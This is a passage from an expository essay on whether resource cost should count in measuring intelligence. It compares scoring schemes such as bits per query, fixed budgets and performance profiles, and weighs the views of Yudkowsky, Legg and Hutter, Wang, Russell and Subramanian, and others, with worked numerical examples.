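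Evolution's computation can be divided in the same way among the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. If each had 10¹¹ neurons and lived for 80 years, their brains ran for a total of about 8 × 10²³ neuron-years. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for evolution is 10³⁴. Each person's share of evolution's computation is therefore about twelve billion times the computation their own brain does in a lifetime, and this ratio doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. Each birth reduces the share slightly but doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

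## Ways to combine achievement and cost

An examiner who has decided which costs to count still has to weigh them against what the agent achieved. Suppose three agents search the same space. A gets 10 bits of optimization power for 1,000 queries, B gets 40 bits for 8,000, and C gets 100 bits for 50,000. Each returns its result only at the end of its search and then stops. If b is the number of bits and n the number of queries, an examiner could score them in at least five ways:

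- *Division*: the score is b/n, the number of bits per query.
- *Fixed budget*: the examiner sets a limit of N queries, and the score is the best b that the agent reaches within it.
- *Cost in the goal*: each query has a price c, in the same units as the achievement, and the score is b − cn.
- *Savings over blind search*: the score is b − log₂ n.
- *Curve*: the examiner finds out what the agent achieves with every possible number of queries, and keeps the whole function b(n) instead of a single number.

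| Scheme | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.002 | A |
| Budget of 10,000 queries | 10 | 40 | 0 | B |
| Cost in the goal, c = 0.001 | 9 | 32 | 50 | C |
| Cost in the goal, c = 0.005 | 5 | 0 | −150 | A |
| Savings over blind search | 0.03 | 27.0 | 84.4 | C |
| Curve | one point | one point | one point | none |

C gets nothing under the budget because it is still searching after 10,000 queries.

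### Division

Yudkowsky's suggestion to divide optimization power by resources was informal. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave the idea a formula. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, starts from the Legg-Hutter measure but lets the examiner choose the weights, so that they can favor the goals and environments that people and practical AI systems actually meet. The result is *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*. In condensed notation, the formula in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) is

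$$\Pi_{\mathrm{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} w(\mu,g,T)\; V(\pi,\mu,g,T)\; \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{Q}\right]$$

- w is the weight of environment μ multiplied by the weight of goal g in that environment.
- T is a period of time. If its length is unsuitable for judging the goal, w is 0.
- V is the reward that agent π can expect during T.
- Q is the amount of resources the agent uses, and E[1/Q] is the average of 1/Q over the amounts it might use.

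Averaging 1/Q strongly favors erratic agents. Consider two agents with the same expected reward. One always uses 1,000 units of resources. The other uses 1 unit half the time and 1,999 the other half, which also averages 1,000. The average of 1/Q is 0.001 for the steady agent and about 0.5 for the erratic one, so the erratic agent scores about 500 times as high.

Dividing by the average amount would remove this quirk, but division would still favor agents that make very few queries. A single random guess uses one query and has an average optimization power of 1.44 bits, so its score is 1.44 bits per query, 144 times A's and 721 times C's. A second guess raises the expected total only to 2.16 bits, or 1.08 per query, and the rate keeps falling with more guesses, so blind search scores best by stopping after one.

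In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) call this kind of measure "seriously flawed" for the same reason. A "hyperactive" agent acts very fast and at random, so its low reward gets multiplied by a huge number. Suppose a skilled program wins 99% of its games and thinks for one second per game, while a random one wins 1% and thinks for a microsecond. Dividing wins by thinking time gives the skilled program 0.99 wins per second and the random one 10,000.

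Economists face the same problem with public projects. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist (2025) agrees with the warning in draft US regulatory guidance that benefit–cost ratios are not meaningful indicators of net benefits. A project that costs $1 and returns $10 has a better ratio than one that costs $1 million and returns $3 million, but the first leaves the public only $9 better off, while the second leaves it $2 million better off.

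Dividing achievement by cost is harmless when the agents reach equally good outcomes, as in the comparison of search methods on the 100-dimensional bowl, because it then ranks them by cost alone.

### A fixed budget

Schaul and colleagues instead give every agent the same amount of time, T, and compare rewards. The agent may use part of T to learn. It chooses when to switch to an evaluation phase, and it can't switch back. The score is the average reward per completed game in the evaluation phase, since a total would again favor hyperactive agents. The game restarts at the switch so that an agent can't switch just before a win it expects and have that win counted.

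The learning phase allows very different agents to be scored on the same scale. An evolutionary method can use most of its time to play thousands of quick games and then play its best strategy, while a program that reasons but doesn't learn can skip the learning phase. Schaul and colleagues considered scoring agents on their improvement between early and late games, but an agent could raise that score by playing badly on purpose at first.

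A budget stops the single guess from winning, since the guess still has only 1.44 bits when the budget runs out. However, the ranking depends on the budget. A comes first with any budget from 1,000 to 7,999 queries, B from 8,000 to 49,999, and C from 50,000 upward. A budget also gives no credit for finishing early, as with the deadline at the lock.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, two computer scientists, used limited resources to define a standard for programs. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program does better on the same machine:

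$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

M is the machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average value of the outcome when M runs program l in those environments. Unlike in the Legg-Hutter measure, the environment keeps running while the agent computes. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time.

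A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of about 2^67,000,000 different programs. At least one must have the best expected results in tournament chess on that computer, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which. They could prove optimality only for much simpler agents, such as a mail sorter that chooses among ready-made procedures for reading addresses.

Bounded optimality is a standard rather than a score, but it separates the quality of a program from the speed of its machine. The two machines that ran the same exhaustive search on the six-digit lock, with a one-hour deadline, had average scores of 0.7 and 19.9 bits. If the code is random and each machine's speed limits the number of tries, no other program could open the lock more often on either machine, so the program is bounded-optimal on both.

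### Cost in the goal

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that the function an agent optimizes can already include any efficiency criteria. If a measure covers many problems, and some of their goals penalize the use of time or energy, wasteful agents automatically score lower on those problems. The definition of intelligence then doesn't need the word "efficient". Schaul and colleagues also mention this option for games, where the rewards can reflect any extra value in finishing early.

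An outcome then consists of a result together with what it cost. Russell and Subramanian give the simplest case, a fixed price c for each unit of time. If an agent takes the same action at time t₂ instead of t₁, the utility falls by

$$c\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

Their examples include consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting. They prove that the best of a set of ready-made procedures is the one with the highest quality minus the cost of its running time.

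If one bit is worth one unit of utility, C is the best of the three agents when a query costs less than 0.0014 bits, B when it costs between 0.0014 and 0.0043, and A when it costs more. These limits are the extra bits gained per extra query. B gains 30 more bits than A for 7,000 more queries, or 0.0043 bits per query, and C gains 60 more than B for 42,000 more, or 0.0014. Above 0.0086 bits per query, a single guess beats all three, whereas under division it wins even when queries cost less than that.

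Someone has to decide how much each resource counts, and the agent may not agree. Exhaustive search still gets a full score on a goal that doesn't mention cost. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) argued that this is correct. In the commenter's view, something is a resource only if the agent could use it for more than one goal, and using it for one makes it unavailable for another. Dividing by resources used is then useful only for intermediate goals, since an agent has no reason to save anything except to serve its ultimate goal. This is a good argument about what an agent should want, but it helps less in comparing agents with different goals, because how much each resource counts depends on the goal.

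Competition between optimizers can determine how much resource use counts against achievement, so the measure doesn't have to specify it. A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end. A slow agent would lose because its rivals act first. But the results may not fit on a single scale, because A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A. Another commenter noted that this can happen among predators.

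### Savings over blind search

Dividing the 2^b queries that blind search needs on average by n shows how many times fewer queries the agent used, and the savings are the logarithm of the result:

$$\log_2 \frac{2^b}{n} = b - \log_2 n$$

B used about 137 million times fewer queries than blind search would need, and C about 2.5 × 10²⁵ times fewer. Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin use a similar logarithm to measure search efficiency in living things. Savings are also a form of division, but measuring achievement in blind queries instead of bits moves C from last place to first.

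A's savings are only 0.03 bits, because it used 1,000 queries on a target for which blind search needs 1,024. Even that slightly overstates A's performance. The best of 1,000 random draws scores 10.8 bits on average, so blind search with the same budget would usually do a little better than A.

Savings fall by one bit each time the number of queries doubles, the same penalty as in Levin complexity. This penalty is right for blind search but extremely lenient for better methods. The evolution strategy on the 100-dimensional bowl gains a bit every three or four queries for as long as it runs, so after the first few queries, searching longer always raises its savings. If C used 50 million queries instead of 50,000, it would lose only ten bits and still score 74.4, far ahead of B, although the difference would matter much more to anyone paying for the queries.

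The savings score also depends on what counts as one problem. An agent that guesses blindly at 100 locks, one after another, needs about 102,400 queries if each lock has 1,024 possible codes. Scored lock by lock, its savings are zero. If the examiner treats all the locks as a single 1,000-bit problem, the savings are 1,000 − 16.6, or 983.4 bits, because blind search on the combined problem would have to guess all 100 codes at once. Dividing bits by queries gives about 0.0098 bits per query either way. A savings score therefore needs a rule for where one problem ends and the next begins, especially in a test that adds up results from many tasks.

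### The whole curve

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's proposal, arguing that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He suggested using a *production function*, which in economics describes how a firm's output depends on inputs such as labor and machines. For an agent, the output would be its performance on a task, and the inputs would include time, memory and the features of its design. One could then ask how much performance rises when a single input increases.

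In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that division is "a very naive method". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, division gives them equal scores, but the second is probably much better designed. The second mind also scores higher on savings if we count each operation as a query, with 39.1 bits saved compared to 0.1 for the first.

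Yudkowsky also asked whether a rate of increase is really less naive than an average rate, since both divide output by resources. The two can differ widely. After 1,000 random draws, blind search has gained an average of 0.0108 bits per draw, but the next draw adds only 0.0014 bits, which is the figure an agent needs when deciding whether to continue.

The curve shows that one agent is clearly better than another if it achieves at least as much with every amount of resources, and more with some. It can't rank every pair of agents, and Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be a partial ordering. Human engineers would still rank above natural selection, because with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments they would make far better products than biology has.

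The figures for A, B and C show only one point on each agent's curve, and in each comparison the agent that achieved more also used more. Further tests could settle how the agents compare at equal resources. If A is blind search, it will reach about 13.8 bits with 8,000 queries, compared with B's 40 bits, and about 16.4 with 50,000, compared with C's 100. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly pointed out that nobody had said how either of the two minds would do with the other's resources, and suggested treating scalability, the ability to use additional resources, as a separate dimension of intelligence.

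Russell and Subramanian call such a curve a *performance profile*. It gives the quality of the agent's answer if the agent is interrupted at time t. They illustrate it with three procedures, which have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Dividing quality by time gives 0.1 per second for all three. But if the deadline is known, the first is best for 3 seconds, the second for 6 and the third for 10.

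If the deadline is uncertain, weighting the profile by the deadline's probabilities gives a single number, the expected quality. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, and the agent runs the three procedures from shortest to longest. It has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that, and the third procedure doesn't finish within the ten seconds. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for running only the 7-second procedure.

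The same calculation works for the three agents, and their ranking again depends on the weights. If every budget up to 100,000 queries is equally likely, A averages 9.9 bits, B 36.8 and C 50. Schaul and colleagues describe another weighting, with half the tests at the smallest budget, a quarter at twice that budget, an eighth at four times, and so on. If the smallest budget is 1,000 queries, A would average 10 bits, B 5 and C 1.6. This is almost exactly the ranking by division, because the weight halves each time the budget doubles. But the single guess no longer wins, because it gets 1.44 bits at every budget and no credit for finishing early.

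Hanson admitted that production functions are hard to apply to minds, because this requires grouping diverse tasks and inputs into a few measurable quantities and then deciding which inputs or features count as the agent's intelligence. He considered this difficult even for human IQ, which researchers have studied extensively.

### Changing units, hardware and prices

A good measure shouldn't change its ranking for arbitrary reasons. The easiest test is a change in the unit of cost, and all five schemes pass it. Counting queries in thousands multiplies every achievement-to-cost ratio by 1,000 and adds about 10 bits to every savings score, so neither ranking changes. A budget or a price only needs to be converted to the new unit.

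The zero point of the achievement is a bigger problem. Bits have a natural zero, but rewards and utilities don't. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 1 with one unit of resources, and another earns 3 with two units. Dividing reward by resources gives them scores of 1 and 1.5. Adding 10 to every reward changes the scores to 11 and 6.5, which reverses the order. None of the other schemes has this problem, provided that savings are calculated only with bits.

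Faster hardware reduces a cost measured in seconds, but not one measured in queries. Suppose all three agents make 1,000 queries a second, and B then moves to a machine ten times as fast. Division now puts B ahead of A, with 50 bits per second against 10. With a budget of ten seconds, C would overtake B if C had a machine five times as fast as the original. Savings are much less sensitive to hardware speed, and B would need a machine about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as fast to overtake C. Schaul and colleagues recommend a unit that depends as little as possible on hardware, such as the number of processor instructions.

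Russell and Subramanian deal with hardware by relaxing their standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some fixed number k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold in the worst case for all sufficiently complex environments:

$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l',\; n > n_0 : \quad V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \,\ge\, V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

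V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the faster machine. The standard treats a constant factor in speed as unimportant, as computer scientists usually do when they compare algorithms. It can even cover every deadline with one program:

1. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far.
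2. For a real deadline of t seconds, it has to complete a procedure meant for at least t seconds. The shortest of these takes less than 2t.
3. Together with all the earlier procedures, that takes less than 4t.
4. On a machine four times as fast, the program is therefore ready before the deadline, with an answer at least as good.

The hardest test of a combined measure is how it weighs resources against each other, because an agent can often save one resource by using more of another. To locate a zero crossing, one method makes 499,999 queries at the same time and another makes 19, one after the other. If each round of waiting counts as w queries, the parallel method has the lower total cost when w is above about 27,777. MeZO saves memory by taking noisier steps, and the black-box clique problem needs few queries but a great deal of computation.

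Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into one number "for simplicity", so changing their relative weights can change the ranking. The 2021 article mentions the alternative of treating each resource as a separate objective and looking for *Pareto-optimal* agents, meaning agents that no other agent beats in one respect without doing worse in another. Setting a separate limit on each resource also avoids weights, but the examiner then has to choose each limit.

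Yudkowsky doubted that using market prices as the exchange rates would work for measuring intelligence. Market prices depend on people's valuations, so we can't use them to measure the intelligence of a whole economy. An agent's own choices are an ambiguous guide to the rates too. If it gives up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the agent may be bad at using its processor. Much of what a mind works with also has no unit price. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and a thousand memories that go into an essay aren't interchangeable.

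Economists can nevertheless separate waste from a poor fit to prices. Aparicio (2013) describes Michael Farrell's 1957 distinction between *technical efficiency*, which measures how close a firm is to the best possible use of its inputs, and *allocative efficiency*, which measures how well its mix of inputs suits market prices. Suppose three agents, D, E and F, solve the same tasks equally well. D uses 2 seconds and 8 gigabytes per task, E uses 8 seconds and 2 gigabytes, and F uses 8 seconds and 8 gigabytes. F is wasteful at any prices. D and E are both technically efficient, and the choice between them depends on prices. If a second costs three times as much as a gigabyte, D's cost is 14 and E's is 26, so E has an allocative efficiency of 14/26, or 0.54.

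*Measuring the Efficiency of Decision Making Units* (Charnes et al., 1978) shows how to calculate a single efficiency score without outside prices. The method scores each agent using the weights that give it the highest score, as long as no agent scores above 1 with those weights. D and E both score 1. F scores 0.625, because giving half the tasks to D and half to E would take an average of 5 seconds and 5 gigabytes, five eighths of what F uses.

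With only one resource and one kind of achievement, this method reduces to division, so it still rates A above C. The scores also depend on which agents are in the comparison. If a new agent solved the tasks with 1 second and 1 gigabyte, D's score would fall from 1 to 0.5.

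## Does cost belong in the definition of intelligence?

Yudkowsky's case for including cost starts from natural selection. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other does. A person who watches both can learn to build either, and might even use a honeycomb structure to make a dam stronger. Deep Blue lacked this breadth because it could only play chess. Natural selection is broad in this sense, since it produced both the bee and the beaver and can improve anything that depends on genes and affects how many descendants an organism leaves.

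Yudkowsky, however, considers evolution "unbelievably stupid" by human standards, because it can discover what works only by trying it out on living organisms millions of times. He quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who says a graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. The student can reason about many possible designs at once instead of imagining quadrillions of experiments one by one. If evolution has power and breadth but isn't intelligent, the definition needs a third ingredient. Yudkowsky adds efficiency, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

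Yudkowsky adds that people sometimes conclude that someone must have designed the butterfly, because they see the finished animal but not the many failures that came before it. A measure based only on outcomes also leaves out those failures.

### Definitions with limits built in

Legg and Hutter list four other definitions that mention resources. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, require appropriate behavior "within some limits of speed and complexity", and the computer scientist David Poole asks for appropriate choices given finite computation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil demands more. He defines intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources", including time, so intelligence depends on how well an agent uses what it has, as in bounded optimality.

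The fourth definition comes from Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which calls intelligence "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition requires a system to be able to work under scarcity, but it doesn't subtract anything for cost. The system's hardware is finite, and it cannot choose when a new task arrives or how soon the task is due. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang contrasts such a system with an ordinary algorithm that takes three seconds. A user who can wait only two seconds gets nothing, and one who waits longer than three gets nothing extra.

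On this view, a program that sorts 34 cards isn't intelligent, because it has a complete method and enough time to carry it out. Wang uses the same idea to explain why people stop calling a problem "AI" once a program can solve it. At that point the program has sufficient knowledge and resources, and the word "computation" is enough to describe what it does.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks a somewhat larger role in the definition, in line with how people talk about animals and human experts. A chess master who sees the right move at once may already know everything the position requires, but few people would say the move took no intelligence.

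### Legg and Hutter's dilemma

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue as follows:

1. Limited computing resources either are an unavoidable part of reality or are not.
2. If they are unavoidable, every agent has them, and the definition doesn't need to mention them.
3. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a new kind of computation that is vastly more powerful than today's. It would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent.

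They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter still value efficiency, and write that a key goal of AI research is to find algorithms with the greatest "efficiency of intelligence", meaning the most intelligence per unit of computation. This phrase makes sense only if the definition of intelligence leaves out computation. If intelligence already meant achievement divided by computation, its efficiency would divide by computation twice.

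### Are resource limits superfluous?

The charge that resource limits add nothing to a definition of intelligence is fair when the definition merely mentions them. Every car has a limited supply of energy, so adding this to the definition of a car would change nothing. But cars differ in how much energy they use, which matters to many buyers. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are concerned with how well an agent uses its resources, and agents with limited resources can differ in this.

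Legg and Hutter's own measure reflects only some physical limits. A limit affects an agent's score only if it changes the agent's actions. An agent with too little memory forgets useful facts and collects less reward. The time and energy an agent uses don't affect its score, because the environment waits for it to act. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would therefore get the highest possible score for chess, although it would lose on time in a tournament.

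AIXI, which gets the highest score, is a more extreme case because no computer can run it. Wang objects that a theory may leave out details but not a defining feature, and counts limited resources as a defining feature of intelligence. Wang also argues that systems with limited resources work differently from systems with unlimited resources, and that adding resources need not make the two more alike.

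Legg and Hutter defend ideal definitions by comparing them to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, but statisticians can check for many, and it would be a mistake to redefine randomness as passing those particular tests. The comparison shows that a standard can be useful even if no one can compute it, but not that Legg and Hutter's standard ranks real agents correctly. More statistical tests bring us closer to the ideal of randomness, whereas adding a time limit can reverse the ranking of two chess programs.

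The limits would be unnecessary if the environment kept running while the agent was thinking, as it does in Russell and Subramanian's definition. A slow agent would then lose reward without a separate penalty for time. Energy use would still carry no penalty unless the goal included one.

### Would a cost term make powerful machines unintelligent?

Wang reads the charge of being "wrong" as aimed at the definition based on insufficient resources. The charge is weaker than it seems, because resources are sufficient only relative to a goal. A computer 10³⁰ times as fast as one that makes a billion tries a second would open the 128-bit lock in a fraction of a second. But if the owner added 100 bits to the code, the faster computer would need about as long as the slower one needed for the original code. Even an unbelievably powerful machine would face tasks beyond its resources, and it could count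 as intelligent if it handled them well. Wang's definition excludes only systems that cannot cope with insufficient resources, such as AIXI.

If a measure of intelligence divides achievement by cost, the result depends on the unit of cost. If cost is measured in seconds, a faster kind of computer raises the score. The faster machine would look wasteful only if its cost were measured as the number of steps an old computer would have needed to do the same work.

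Legg and Hutter make a related objection to a test by W. D. Smith that uses only problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. They argue that if a breakthrough allowed agents to solve some problems outside P, those agents would surely be more intelligent. This is a good reason not to restrict the problems, and it supports giving more credit for harder ones. But it concerns which problems an agent can solve, not the resources it uses to solve them.

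### What the rat example leaves open

A rat's brain has about 200 million neurons and a human's has about 86 billion. If we measured intelligence as achievement divided by the number of neurons, a rat with human abilities would be about 430 times as intelligent as a human. Few people would accept this, so the example is a persuasive argument against adjusting for brain size.

The example of a rat with human-level learning does not count against penalizing an agent for the queries it uses, because such a rat needs no more lessons than a human does. People's judgment often changes when the number of lessons differs. If two students end up equally good at geometry, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, most people would call the first one brighter. Legg and Hutter accept something similar when they describe fast learners as "data efficient". Thinking time matters to people too.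 A rat that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than a person who gave the same answers in a minute.

The example is weaker evidence about computation. The rat's small brain presumably performs fewer operations than a human's, and we still wouldn't rank the rat higher. But people can't see the operations in a brain, so their everyday judgments may ignore them. We might also credit the brain's design rather than the rat. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where two minds may achieve results at the same rate although one is better designed.

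Yudkowsky's main example is thus about trials, while Legg and Hutter's is about hardware, and a single measure can be consistent with both. A program that searched the way natural selection does would score badly under Legg and Hutter's formula wherever late success earns less, even though the formula has no cost term.

We can separate the two positions by comparing agents that make equally few real trials but use very different amounts of computation. Suppose a computer simulates billions of generations of organisms and builds only the best design, while an engineer reaches the same design by reasoning. Each makes one real trial, which succeeds. They score equally under Legg and Hutter's formula, but the engineer scores far higher under Yudkowsky's definition. Anyone who thinks evolution is unintelligent because it searches so crudely should probably say the same of the simulation, which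 is a reason to count computation as well as trials. Someone who objects only to the enormous number of failed organisms has no such reason.

### Wealth and hardware

Performance also depends on resources outside the agent. A participant in the online discussion *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* pointed out that a billion dollars would have helped anyone between 1900 and 2020 achieve most of their goals, in any job or country. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, wealth would seem to be a kind of intelligence.

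Legg and Hutter's formula can treat money as part of the environment rather than the agent, because it tests every agent in the same environments, with the same money available. But it treats the agent's computer as part of the agent. If a company with a billion dollars spends it on processors and runs the same program on them with a much deeper search, the money no longer counts as part of the environment, and the score goes up. A measure that penalizes computation would treat the billion dollars more consistently, whether the company kept it in the bank or spent it on processors.

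### Two words for two quantities

One compromise, which Yudkowsky recommends, is to use "optimization power" for an agent's raw impact and "intelligence" for how well it uses its resources. A better general can win with fewer troops, but if two equally intelligent agents fight, the one with more resources will usually win.

Luke Muehlhauser adopted this usage in 2013 as director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* starts from Legg and Hutter's definition but calls the ability it describes optimization power. If two agents have about the same optimization power but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be "optimizing more intelligently". MIRI therefore used "intelligence" to mean optimization power divided by resources, while admitting that this was imprecise.

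The two camps then have names for the same two quantities, but they use "intelligence" for different ones:

| | What an agent achieves | Achievement per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | intelligence | efficiency of intelligence |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI | optimization power | intelligence |

Using separate words for power and intelligence resolves the rat case, because both sides can agree that the rat has the same power as a human and uses less brain to get it. The risk is that other people will misunderstand the words. On the Yudkowsky–MIRI usage, a machine with more power than all of humanity could still count as less intelligent than a mouse if it used enough electricity. A reader who heard only that the machine was less intelligent than a mouse might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

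### Difficulty without expenditure

Another compromise, used in Kosoy's measure, is to give agents more credit for harder tasks without penalizing them for the resources they use. The rat and the human then get equal credit for equal results, and a new kind of computer doesn't lose points for being powerful.

Legg and Hutter's paper contains some support for this position. They note that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks, which are trivial for machines and so don't seem to test a machine's intelligence in any meaningful way. This judgment is about difficulty. They also praise Hernández-Orallo's *C-Test*, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. The test rates the difficulty of its questions by Levin complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a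 complexity of 12 because it interleaves one series that runs backward through the alphabet with another that skips every second letter. Computation thus helps determine how hard a question is, but the test doesn't deduct anything for the computation a test taker uses.

Legg and Hutter suggest weighting environments by Levin complexity or a speed prior in a practical version of their measure. They find it reasonable to count running time because we wouldn't usually call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. This change would take into account the environment's computation but not the agent's.

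Counting only difficulty does not answer Yudkowsky's argument about evolution. An eye is extremely hard to design, so natural selection would get full credit for it no matter how many organisms died. Supporters of this position must either accept that result or treat the failed trials as part of the outcome.

### Two proposals from 2026

Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* compares six definitions of intelligence by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that a good scientific definition should be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction, which doesn't include a cost term.

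Chen groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Wang's and rejects both as too broad. Viruses that infect several species and tardigrades that survive freezing adapt well, but few people call them intelligent. This is an objection to defining intelligence as adaptation. It does not test whether Wang's clause about limited resources improves the definition, so the comparison is only weak evidence against including cost.

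Chen also rejects learning efficiency, the basis of Chollet's definition. Children learn some things more efficiently than adults, so by this definition intelligence would decline as people grow up. If one student learns faster at first but another learns faster near the end, it is unclear which is more efficient. These are problems for any measure that reduces learning to a single rate. But Chen describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, while learners that receive more information score lower in Chollet's formula, which leaves out only computation.

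Chen's proposal accounts for time through the testing conditions. Chen distinguishes planning from quick reactions, such as jumping out of the way of a truck, and recommends testing reactions with little time and only one attempt. A slow agent would fail such a test even without an explicit penalty for slowness.

Wang had already applied the same four criteria in 2019 and chosen a definition that includes resource limits, so Carnap's criteria don't settle the matter by themselves. Wang acknowledges in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that researchers have to weigh the criteria against one another and that the weights are subjective.

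Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, proposed a definition based on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. It calls intelligence a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. Three quantities describe a system:

- *Adaptive reach*, A, is the probability that the system achieves its goal, averaged over a chosen range of environments.
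- *Useful structure*, C_u, is the number of bits that the system's internal state contains about the parts of the future that matter for the goal, beyond what its past observations already reveal.
- *Acquisition efficiency* is the gain in useful structure divided by W, the energy that the system turns into waste heat while learning:

$$I_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta C_u}{W}$$

Djordjevic uses three small agents as an illustration. In each of eight training rounds, an agent sees two random bits, only one of which determines the correct action. The first agent learns to use the relevant bit, the second memorizes all four combinations, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic then tests the agents in 1,000 environments with different numbers of irrelevant bits. He measures energy in units of the least heat that erasing one bit can produce.

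| Agent | Useful bits | Energy used in training | Acquisition efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memorizes the table | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Remembers the irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first two agents make no mistakes in training, but the second does much worse afterwards. Adaptive reach shows this without reference to energy. The difference in efficiency follows from the assumption that the table needs three erasures per round and the rule needs two.

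The proposal gives more support to measuring cost than to building it into a single score. Djordjevic wants researchers to report all three quantities as a profile, because a trained system that has stopped learning has "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence". None of the three includes the energy a system uses after training. Legg and Hutter could also repeat their objection that resource limits are superfluous, since removing "resource-bounded" from the definition would leave all three formulas unchanged.

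### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Much of the argument about cost looks like the quarrel Carnap faced over the word "probability". Some scholars used the word to mean how strongly evidence supports a statement, and others used it to mean how often something happens in the long run. Carnap concluded that these were two concepts and that neither could replace the other. In the argument about cost, once both sides know what the rat can do and how large its brain is, they have no fact left to disagree about. Legg and Hutter say that their measure is meaningful whether or not one considers it a measure of intelligence.

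Some of the disagreement is about facts and research goals, not just words. Wang claims that systems with limited resources don't simply approach the behavior of unlimited ones. If that is true, studying AIXI may teach engineers little about building real systems. Wang also distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which gives researchers a goal. The choice of goal matters because a team that aims for the highest reward regardless of the resources required will probably build something different from a team that aims to do well on a small computer.

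Researchers can make progress without settling on one definition, however. MIRI's essay points out that engineers never had a precise definition of a self-driving car. They measured accident rates, speed and how much of the time the car could drive itself. In 1995, for example, a car called Navlab drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. People could recognize this as an advance without combining that percentage with the car's fuel consumption.

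Which quantity to use depends on the purpose. An agent's past achievement is usually enough to predict how it will perform under the same conditions as the test. If the time limit or hardware will change, we also need to know how its achievement varies with resources.

An examiner comparing two designs has to take resources into account, because otherwise a poor program on a large computer can beat a better one on a small computer. Testing both with the same resources avoids having to decide how many bits of achievement a second of computing time is worth. To predict which of two finished systems will win a contest, the examiner should test each on its own hardware.

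For *forecasting impact*, achievement comes first. MIRI's essay says that we usually care about performance, for instance whether an AI can do a job well enough to replace human workers. But replacement also depends on price. A system that did an accountant's work perfectly for $10,000 an hour would replace few accountants, while the same system at $10 an hour could replace many. A forecaster therefore needs separate figures for achievement and price, because a combined score could rise a thousandfold from a drop in price alone.

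## Measurements that charge for resources

Researchers already count resources when they measure organisms and AI systems, including seconds, actions, dollars, energy or evaluations, depending on the study. An agent that looks efficient by one count can look wasteful by another, and some results also depend heavily on what the agent is compared with.

### Amoebas and flatworms

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of intelligence that also applies to organisms without brains. (The biologist Michael Levin is not the Leonid Levin of Levin complexity.) They describe a problem by the states an organism can be in, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a score for each state, and how far ahead the organism can look. Each move has a cost, for example in seconds or units of energy. The measure is

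$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

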